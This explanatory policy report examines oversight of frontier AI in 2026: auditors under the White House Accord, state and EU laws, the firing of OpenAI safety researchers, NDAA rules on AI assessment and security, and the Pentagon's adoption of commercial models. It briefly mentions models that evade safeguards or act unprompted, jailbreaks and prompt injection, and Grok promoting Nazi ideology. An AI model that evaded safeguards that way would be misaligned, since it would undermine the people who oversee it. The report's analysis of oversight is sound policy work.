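Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) noted that the new order closely resembled it. The main difference was legal force. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry, to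 make developers report their safety test results, and the government gave up this use of a defense power.

The agencies had until August 1 to set up the process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The result was confidential, and on September 9 a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Lawmakers had already criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" in August (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026).

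### Should defense research centers do the testing?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a rejected organization has no way to know why it was turned down.

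The objection is a good one, even though the Treasury and CISA help the NSA develop the benchmarks. Suppose the NSA sets the threshold at breaking into ten simulated networks, and a model breaks into only nine, but unusually fast. The agency could decide that the model falls short, or change the threshold, and the public would never know there had been a choice.

Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are nonprofit or university-run organizations that work mainly for the government. Her candidates are centers at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which the Air Force founded in 1951 to work on air defense. The centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't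 depend on money from AI companies. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

This arrangement would separate the assessors from the developers better than METR's access agreements do. It would separate them less from the NSA, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and the Pentagon would appoint the assessors. The Pentagon also buys frontier models and wants them quickly. A center that gets most of its income from the Pentagon might hesitate to report that a model the Pentagon wanted was dangerous. The operational test office faces a similar problem, and Congress dealt with it by putting protections for the office's director into law. A research center would need something comparable, such as a right to send its findings to Congress unedited.

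Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money. The larger limitation is that her proposal leaves the process voluntary, so better assessors could still review only the models that developers chose to submit.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of checks:

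- Internal controls should monitor the model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from getting into other people's systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board should oversee all of this and receive the auditors' reports.

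The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December deadline for auditors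 by signing a contract.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who said that speed defines victory in AI, is one of the task force's vice chairs. He now helps oversee the promises of companies whose models his department is trying to adopt faster.

An auditor that the company chooses, pays and can replace has a conflict of interest. After the Enron scandal, Congress addressed the same problem in financial auditing with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors now hires a public company's auditor, the auditor may not sell the company certain other services, and a separate board inspects the auditors. The White House Accord has a similar committee, but it creates no body to inspect AI auditors. Without such a body, an auditor could approve work it hasn't properly checked, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod.

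The auditor will also examine the company's controls, which is different from testing the model. An audit might confirm that OpenAI's monitors alert a person within 15 minutes without establishing that the model is safe enough to release. Still, an auditor who spent a day checking connections could have found the internet link in Anthropic's test environment.

### Which duties are binding?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws for frontier developers, but only the EU's law lets officials take a model off the market.

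California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report when they release a new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

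The law makes some voluntary practices mandatory. A company can now be fined for breaking its own published framework, which it could not be when OpenAI published its first one in 2023. But the company still writes the framework and may change it if it publishes its reasons. It must also disclose how far it used outside evaluators, though it doesn't have to use any.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The prohibition would have come closer than any other American rule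 to the Pentagon's practice of refusing to accept a risk, although the developer would still have been the first to judge the risk.

Both state laws could be short-lived. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, but Congress had not enacted it by July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

The EU's stricter AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before then, the Commission had to negotiate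 access, and PPC Land reports that it reached an agreement with Anthropic around the start of June for access to the company's Mythos model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with two main exceptions: when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while few such evaluators exist, but it also gives companies an incentive not to search very hard.

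Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the EU has no equivalent of an aircraft certificate for AI. The Commission can act after a release, and that threat may lead a developer to hold back a doubtful model. Nobody will know how strong a deterrent this is until the Commission first tries to use the power against a major company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who depend on a company's permission also depend on its employees. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. They were Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak was the lead author of the safety case sketch for an imaginary agent that might steal data.

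The researchers replied in an open letter on October 8, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They wrote that how people had communicated about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

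Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

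OpenAI answered on October 9 that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An AI company has legitimate secrets, and an employee who sends them outside the agreed channels may deserve to lose their job even if the recipient is trustworthy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system for protecting such material, with six levels of confidentiality. The system reduces the danger of a leak but doesn't give an employee permission to share the material.

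Even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate, the case shows a weakness in outside evaluation. An evaluator can request only the records it knows about, and it often learns about them from employees. METR's investigators thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting data during an unusually busy period. Employees who think a badly judged message could end their careers will probably send fewer messages, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. The dismissals did not end OpenAI's cooperation with evaluators, since it let four outside organizations start working inside the company in November.

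California's law protects employees in this position only when they work on serious safety risks and report certain dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to act. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

### What would show that a checker is independent?

The best evidence of a checker's independence would be that it published a conclusion the developer disputed and still got the same access to the next model. A long series of favorable reports shows little, because it could mean that the models were good or that the checker was afraid of losing access. For a paid auditor, the equivalent evidence would be that the company renewed the contract after a damaging report. The President must tell Congress why he removed the director of operational testing, and AI companies could similarly promise to explain publicly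 why they replaced an auditor.

Even before any dispute, contracts would show who chose the scope, who could end the work early and who approved the final text. METR disclosed most of this about its six-day investigation at OpenAI, which is why outsiders can judge it.

To test an auditor's technique, someone who works for neither the auditor nor the company could hide 20 known faults in a copy of the company's monitoring system and count how many the auditor finds. An auditor who found only three would be a poor safeguard, even if it were independent. The auditor should also be able to draw its own sample from a complete set of records. An auditor who had received only the records that Anthropic searched in July would have missed the January incident, just as Anthropic did.

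A power to block a release is harder to judge, because a company that expects a refusal may never ask for approval. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by its own decision, so that case doesn't show whether an outsider can block a release. Clear evidence would be a case where an outsider delayed a model that a company wanted to release, for a published reason. The accord's board committees, due to meet by the end of January 2027, could provide weaker evidence sooner if the companies publish their auditors' names, contract terms and findings.

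## What defense law and contracts now ask of AI suppliers

The Pentagon can demand evidence from an AI company without any new law, because it can refuse to buy. Congress has begun to add its own demands, but those enacted so far mainly require Pentagon officials to write test standards and assess the AI they use. One will impose requirements directly on suppliers, and it covers theft and tampering rather than errors the model makes.

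Most of these rules come from the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress treats the act as a must-pass bill, which makes it a convenient way to pass AI rules. They count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on December 18, 2025. The fiscal 2027 act was still a bill on December 8, 2026.

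| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | Older habit it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1533: assessing AI models | Enacted | The Pentagon | Written standards and tests tied to a use |
| Section 1512: AI security policy | Enacted | The Pentagon | Hazard analysis, for attacks only |
| Section 1513: AI security framework | Enacted | Suppliers, once the Pentagon changes its purchasing rules | Requirements in the contract |
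| Sections 6602 and 6603: intelligence agencies | Enacted | The agencies | Testing before purchase, and tracking in service |
| House program for AI incidents | Proposed | Mainly the Pentagon | Accident investigation |
| House 30-day deployment goal | Proposed | The Pentagon | None, though it keeps existing test rules |
| House and Senate rules on autonomous weapons | Proposed | The Pentagon | Operational testing and formal approval |
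| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Proposed | Suppliers with large contracts | Reporting faults to the customer |
| Pentagon manual on operational tests of AI | Guidance | The Pentagon | Operational testing |
| October 2026 procurement memo | Guidance | Pentagon buyers, and suppliers through contracts | Requirements in the contract |
| British JSP 936 | Guidance | The Ministry of Defence, and suppliers through contracts | Checks throughout a system's life |

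### The assessment team

Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers built a model, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). It must also set out how to validate models and how long that should take.

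The team must match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the intended use and create a process for reviewing and approving uses. Matching depth to risk revives a central idea of the Pentagon's system safety standard, which bases the amount of work on the harm that software could do in its setting. Assessing each use also lets officials write requirements for a particular job, such as summarizing supply contracts, even if nobody can write them for the whole model.

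The Pentagon has four deadlines:

- By June 1, 2026, it must set up the team.
- By January 1, 2027, it must name the organizations that will lead on AI in each area of its work.
- By June 1, 2027, the team must finish the framework.
- By January 1, 2028, the Pentagon must finish assessing all its major AI systems.

Whether it met the first deadline is unclear. Congress asked for a briefing within 30 days after each step is completed, but not for a public announcement. A missed deadline doesn't trigger a briefing, because the 30 days start only when the step is completed.

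The last deadline comes 744 days after the act became law, enough time for a developer that replaced its model every 75 days to do so nine times. Section 1533 doesn't require an assessment before the Pentagon starts using a system or bar the use of one that does badly. The law on major weapons is stricter because it blocks full production until the operational test is complete.

The definition of a major AI system also leaves out some dangerous software. To qualify, a system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or the department's other work, and be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Suppose the Army trains 300 soldiers to use the air-defense software described earlier. That software would have too few users to qualify, even though a mistake could kill a friendly pilot. A writing assistant with 600 users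 could qualify if it were connected to a sensitive enough network. The air-defense software would still need an operational test if it belonged to a major weapon program, but a smaller program might not be covered by either rule.

Congress gave seats on the team to the officials who buy weapons for each service, the Pentagon's information and AI officers, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who has pressed for faster adoption of AI. It did not guarantee a seat for the operational test office, which has the department's most independent testers, but the Secretary may add it.

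Lawfare, a publication on national security law, considers section 1533 somewhat cautious compared with the Pentagon's AI strategy, which accepts more risk in exchange for speed. The two do differ, but Congress also included "rapid development or procurement" in the team's purpose. The team must find ways to reuse other agencies' assessments, which could save time, though less if the other agency had tested the model for a different use.

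### Security requirements for suppliers

Section 1512 required the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for all its AI by mid-June 2026, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must deal with threats such as jailbreaks, tampering with a model, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. It must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring to protect systems from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", a purpose that does not cover a model simply giving a wrong answer. The Pentagon also had to give Congress a review of its AI security by August 31, 2026.

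Section 1513 is the provision that applies to suppliers. The Secretary must develop a security framework and then amend the defense purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (ETO AGORA, 2025) covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. They would have to protect source code, training data, model weights and the software used to evaluate the model's trustworthiness. The strictest requirements should give about as much protection as the government's own national security systems have.

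This returns the Pentagon to its old role as a customer that writes requirements into contracts. But Congress set no deadline for the framework or the new purchasing rules, and asked only for a progress update within 180 days. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development. And protecting a model's weights doesn't prevent the model from making errors, such as mistaking friendly jets for missiles.

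Congress also gave some protection to testers. Section 1507 bars the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests unless he first gives Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The section doesn't reverse Hegseth's cuts to the operational test office.

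### Intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies have more specific instructions. Their chief AI officer must set testing standards in proportion to risk for common uses such as machine translation and recognizing objects in images, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. The standards must cover performance, safety and lawfulness. Naming the uses helps testers decide what to measure, such as how often a translation reverses the meaning of a sentence. The agencies' AI policies must also apply, as far as possible, to publicly available models that run on classified systems.

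The same officer must set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test models before acquiring them. This is the enacted rule closest to an acceptance test, but Congress didn't require agencies to test every model before buying it or to reject one that fails.

Under Section 6602, the head of each intelligence agency must track how well its AI works, including how safe it is, whether the agency built the system or bought it. The agencies will also get model contract terms on rights to technical data and requirements for datasets, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025). Agencies must consider these terms but don't have to use them. Insisting on them could restore some of the access that the Pentagon gave up when it turned to off-the-shelf products.

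### A 30-day goal and a clause on testing

A House subcommittee's draft for fiscal 2027 would write Hegseth's 30-day target into law. The draft, published in May 2026 in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require the chief digital and AI officer to create a framework for rapid deployment, with the goal of getting AI systems onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework wouldn't cover software that belongs to a single weapon program.

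The draft also requires the framework to comply with "all applicable requirements for test and evaluation". Legally, this clause should take precedence over the 30-day goal, because officials would have a duty to follow the test rules but can miss an objective without breaking the law. If a required test took 45 days, the model would have to wait until the test was finished.

However, the clause protects only rules that already apply, and few may apply to an office chatbot. The law on operational tests covers only major weapons, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive Pentagon policy, which would leave the clause with nothing to protect. The draft directs officials to align rapid deployment with sections 1512 and 1513, the security provisions, but doesn't mention section 1533. The assessment framework might still count as an applicable requirement once it exists.

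Officials would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize and deploy a model, and report to Congress each year on progress toward a 30-day target. Because the reports would not have to include how many faults officials found, an official who rushed a test would look better in them than one who took another week and found a dangerous fault.

Thirty days can still be enough for serious testing. To show that a model makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 100 contract summaries, the Pentagon would need 299 trials without a failure, by the formula given earlier. An expert spending ten minutes on each could judge them in about 50 hours. At the same pace, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 21 experts working eight hours every day for the full 30 days. For either test, the Pentagon would have to define a serious error and collect realistic contracts in advance. It could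 then repeat the test whenever the developer released a new model.

The draft instead emphasizes reusing earlier authorization documents. Reuse is sensible for the parts of a system that stay the same, such as the servers, but riskier for a new model, whose behavior may have changed in unintended ways.

The same subcommittee proposed a stricter rule for quantum computers. Once the Pentagon had a policy for checking them, it could not develop or acquire one without first verifying and validating it. The Secretary could waive this rule for a particular machine, but would have to justify the waiver to Congress within 15 days. The 30-day section has no comparable ban for AI models.

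By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The December 8 text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes the House's proposed directory of test facilities, a section on an alternative test pathway for some programs, and a new section on deputy directors for the operational test office. The pathway section has the same title as the one in *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The AI provisions described here are the committees' versions from May and June, not final law.

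### Incident reports and autonomous weapons

The House draft would also create a program for reporting AI incidents across the department. Incidents would include events that caused unintended harm, cases in which a system operated outside its approved limits, and near misses that could have caused significant harm. For example, the department should get a report if a planning model routed a convoy over a bridge that doesn't exist and a soldier noticed the error before the convoy left.

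For the most serious incidents, those that need a department-wide response, officials would have to write a corrective plan and then confirm that the fixes were in place "before continued operational use". This would restore two defense practices, accident investigation and the power to stop using a system. Congress would get an annual unclassified report through 2031 that includes the number of incidents. But the draft doesn't require the report to include how often the systems were used, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from the report alone.

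Contractors and their employees could report incidents through a protected channel. The protection seems to cover only retaliation by the department, so it might not help an engineer whose company fired them for reporting. This omission is significant given that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

The Senate committee's bill would set up a similar incident repository. It goes further on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy, currently requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. The bill would make that review a legal requirement, which would put it outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and shut it down, and that the system record how it selected targets.

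The operational test office would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, so Congress could give it this duty without enough people to do the work.

The House draft would instead give the Pentagon a year to rewrite the directive. It would extend the policy to AI that recommends or materially influences the use of force, so the air-defense software would be covered even if its supplier said it only gives advice. Officials would sort systems by factors such as autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of an error, much as the system safety standard does for software.

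The wording on updates is weaker. The subcommittee's summary says the section provides for "rapid revalidation", which means checking a changed system again. But the text itself calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities", or putting them into use, after a material change to software, models or data. Another clause requires operational testing in proportion to risk, so the Pentagon couldn't ignore testing altogether, but its policy could let some new versions into service without a fresh test.

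Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the House generally favored industry while the Senate was sometimes more rigid. One Senate section would bind suppliers directly by changing the purchasing rules to stop them from using government data to train commercial models. That would protect the government's data but give the Pentagon no more evidence about how the models behave.

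### What the Banks-Gillibrand bill would require

A bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make companies report problems to the Pentagon if they have AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet certain other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations.

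The companies would have to disclose who has access to their model weights and training, along with their security measures and any thefts or sabotage. They would also have to report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. This resembles the hazard log that a weapons supplier keeps for the government.

A company would have 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. For a material weakness in a model, or worrying behavior, it would have seven days after deciding for itself that the problem was material. Neither deadline would speed up detection. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 break-in until August, so the seven days would have started in August at the earliest.

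The company would have to certify at least once every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would be vouching only for its own paperwork, without the outside approval that an aircraft certificate requires. If the company released models as often as OpenAI has recently, that paperwork could describe a model it had already replaced.

The $100 million threshold could be hard to apply. The four companies that won contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025 would meet it if the regulations counted the maximum value, but might not if they counted only money spent. A developer without a large defense contract would have no obligations to the Pentagon under this bill, even if its model were very dangerous.

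The bill's sponsors emphasize different dangers. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks wants to stop insider threats and protect American technology from foreign rivals, and the bill's official name is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. His reasons may make the bill easier to pass, but regulations focused on spies could leave out ordinary failures. As Vincent describes it, the bill requires companies to report problems but not to run particular tests.

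### Test manuals and contract language

The Pentagon had guidance on testing AI before Congress passed these rules. In December 2024, the operational test office issued a manual instructing program officials on how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. The research and engineering office followed in February 2025 with a guidebook that advises them on developmental testing. A supplier has to follow either one only if its contract requires it, and the Pentagon can change both without asking Congress.

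The British Ministry of Defence published its own AI policy, JSP 936 (*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*), in November 2024. It covers AI from planning and data through verification, validation and use. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for making sure their organization follows it, which preserves the older practice of making a named person answerable for a risk. Like the Pentagon's manual, JSP 936 binds the ministry's own staff and applies to suppliers through contracts. British suppliers may also have to write a safety case under Defence Standard 00-56, a requirement with no general equivalent in the American rules. Officials can then ask for the argument that a system is safe as well as the test results.

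The Pentagon can write detailed demands into AI contracts when it chooses to. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on October 20, 2026, the department's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent buyers a memo on President Trump's order against "woke AI". The order requires language models to be truthful, admit uncertainty and avoid favoring an ideology. Tenaglia called compliance mandatory, though officials can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

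The memo came with three templates. One helps officials choose which information a supplier must provide, another lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the third provides language for the final contract. Officials must get enough information to judge whether the model complies. That may be difficult when the supplier is a reseller, because the original developer usually knows more about the model.

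Some of these principles would be fairly easy to test. An official could ask a model 1,000 questions about military equipment, including some that nobody can answer from the available records, and count how often it made something up. Ideological neutrality is harder to measure because people disagree about what a neutral answer is. The memo relies mainly on supplier documents, but buyers could use the same kind of template to require a measured failure rate for the job the model will do.

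## What the Pentagon does when it fields commercial models

Between July 2025 and May 2026, the Pentagon signed contracts with four frontier developers and then approved commercial AI for its classified networks. Its announcements during that period cite security approvals and the number of people using the systems, but include nothing about how often the models are wrong.

### From four contracts to classified networks

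The July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) wanted the companies to help develop "agentic AI workflows" for many kinds of military work. In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps on its own. The contracts' stated purpose is too broad to write a test for. The announcement includes no performance requirement or acceptance test, although the contracts may.

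According to the same announcement, staff could already use generative models inside the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyze battlefield data and find targets.

The choice of xAI raised a question about screening because, as SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments in US AI* (2025) pointed out, its chatbot, Grok, had recently promoted Nazi ideology. A customer who treated this as a fault would have asked what caused it and what xAI had changed. The CDAO may have done so privately, but its announcement doesn't mention the episode.

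On December 9, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. It started with a version of Google's Gemini, which Google Cloud (2025) expected to reach 3 million people. Hegseth told staff they could use it for tasks such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The Pentagon later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

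Google did have to meet security standards. Its service held two government authorizations, FedRAMP High and Impact Level 5, the second of which allows it to handle sensitive but unclassified information. Officials grant these authorizations after examining how a cloud service controls access, protects data and responds to intrusions. An individual subscriber could never demand this, so the Pentagon was using some of its power as a customer. But neither authorization measures how often a service outputs a made-up regulation when an officer asks for one, which can happen even when every document is secure.

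The January 2026 AI strategy made GenAI.mil one of its leading projects, GovCIO Media reported, so the monthly progress reports on it were to focus on deployment speed. In a speech that month, Hegseth again listed testing among the obstacles to AI and said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He didn't announce any results showing how accurate GenAI.mil's models were.

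On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on classified networks. It first named SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026). The Department of War's official notice, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, contains no test results, although the systems are meant to support decisions in "complex operational environments", a more dangerous job than writing documents.

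The notice instead reports that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months, sending tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. It says users had cut many tasks "from months to days", but doesn't name the tasks or explain how anyone measured the time saved. If the total was 20 million prompts, the average user had sent about 15, or three a month. If one answer in 10,000 contained a serious error, users would have received 2,000 such answers. The real number could be much higher or lower, and readers can't estimate it from the published figures.

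In July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator and longtime critic of Hegseth's testing cuts, wrote to him that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details about testing or safeguards. She asked how it validates AI-generated targeting information, what tests it runs to compare different companies' models for a particular use, and why it had chosen Reflection. Reflection had not yet publicly released any model, so outside researchers had nothing to test, though the Pentagon may have had private access.

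### The test office loses half its staff

The Pentagon's most independent testers had much less capacity by the time these systems arrived. The operational test office had 94 staff (82 civilians and 12 military members) before Hegseth's order of May 27, 2025, according to Military Times. The order cut the staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military members and one senior leader), ended all contractor support within seven days, and put the office's senior executives on leave.

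Hegseth had justified the cuts by calling some of the office's work redundant. Warren replied that it was hardly efficient to gut the office that makes sure equipment is safe.

The same order replaced the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, with another acting director, Carroll Quade, who had overseen testing for the Navy. Quade was still acting director when the office published its annual report in March 2026, more than a year after O'Toole had taken the acting role. Hegseth could replace an acting director with a memo, but the President must explain to Congress why he removes a confirmed one.

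GAO audited the reorganization and published its findings in June 2026. Its count of authorized civilian positions shows where the cuts fell and how far the office had recovered by January:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
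| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office also shortened the list of programs it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but not by enough to make up for the lost staff. The four warfare areas had 62 civilian positions before the staff cut, or about one for every four programs on the 2024 list. They had 17 in June 2025, about one for every ten programs on the shorter list, and 28 in January 2026, about one for every six. These ratios are rough because they leave out military staff and contractors and the dates don't match exactly.

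The staff who oversee individual programs also told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought troops were now more likely to get weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The position counts support their account, although people who have just lost colleagues may stress the damage. GAO did find that the changes had streamlined some processes.

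DOT&E, the operational test office, combined some entries on its list and removed programs that no longer met its criteria, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It dropped a chemical weapons detector, for example, because the design had stabilized and no major upgrades remained. The shorter list therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 92 weapons escaped scrutiny.

Programs on a faster buying route, the middle tier of acquisition, are a bigger concern. Only 15 of about 110 of these programs were on the list in February 2026, according to an August letter from members of the armed services committees (U.S. Senate, 2026). Some of the office's staff feared the services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

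The lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the cuts, and asked who had calculated the promised savings of more than $300 million a year. They also objected that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. The law requires an unclassified version, and these reports are the best account most people outside the government have of how well American weapons work.

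### What the testers reported about AI

According to its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E was still preparing to test AI. It said testers needed more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI systems. It planned to study what expertise the department's testers lacked after the recent cuts.

Its cyber assessment program was also still developing methods for evaluating AI. In October 2024 the program took part in an event that set attacking and defending AI systems against each other, and it later held three working groups on assessment methods and tools. The report counts one AI assessment among the program's 17 assessments of special capabilities that year. Most of this work concerns whether an enemy could attack an AI system, rather than whether the system gives correct answers when nobody is attacking it.

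The oversight list of September 30, 2025, doesn't include Maven by name. The office may cover it as part of another program, and the armed services have their own test teams, so someone may still be testing it. GenAI.mil launched after that date. It could qualify for the list now, because one criterion is strong interest from Congress or the department, and Hegseth personally announced the platform to the whole workforce.

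The list already includes office software, such as the Pentagon's version of Microsoft's email and collaboration tools. That software's recent history suggests that being on the list guarantees little. In August 2025, a military test organization assessed how well the software resists cyberattacks at Impact Level 5, the same security level as Gemini on GenAI.mil. The operational test office had too few staff to observe the assessment. No other part of the department's program to modernize its office technology had an operationally realistic test that fiscal year.

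A test of medical billing software shows what the office can contribute when it does get involved. The military's electronic health records use commercial products, and testers watched staff use a new billing component in fiscal 2023. Front desk staff could register patients, and medical coders could assign codes. But the front desk often left out details the billing staff needed, partly because of poor training, and someone later had to correct the claims by hand. The office concluded that the component didn't work for the billing process as a whole.

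A test of the software alone could easily have missed this failure, because it came from how people passed work to one another. An AI tool could fail in the same way. An officer might accept a supply summary that omits one delivery date, and the problem would appear a week later at a depot where nobody knew that AI had written the summary.

### The dispute with Anthropic

As the Pentagon adopted commercial models, it also tried to remove limits on how it could use them. According to Warren, its agreement with Anthropic had barred using Claude for mass surveillance within the United States and for lethal autonomous weapons. The January 2026 strategy then called for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use".

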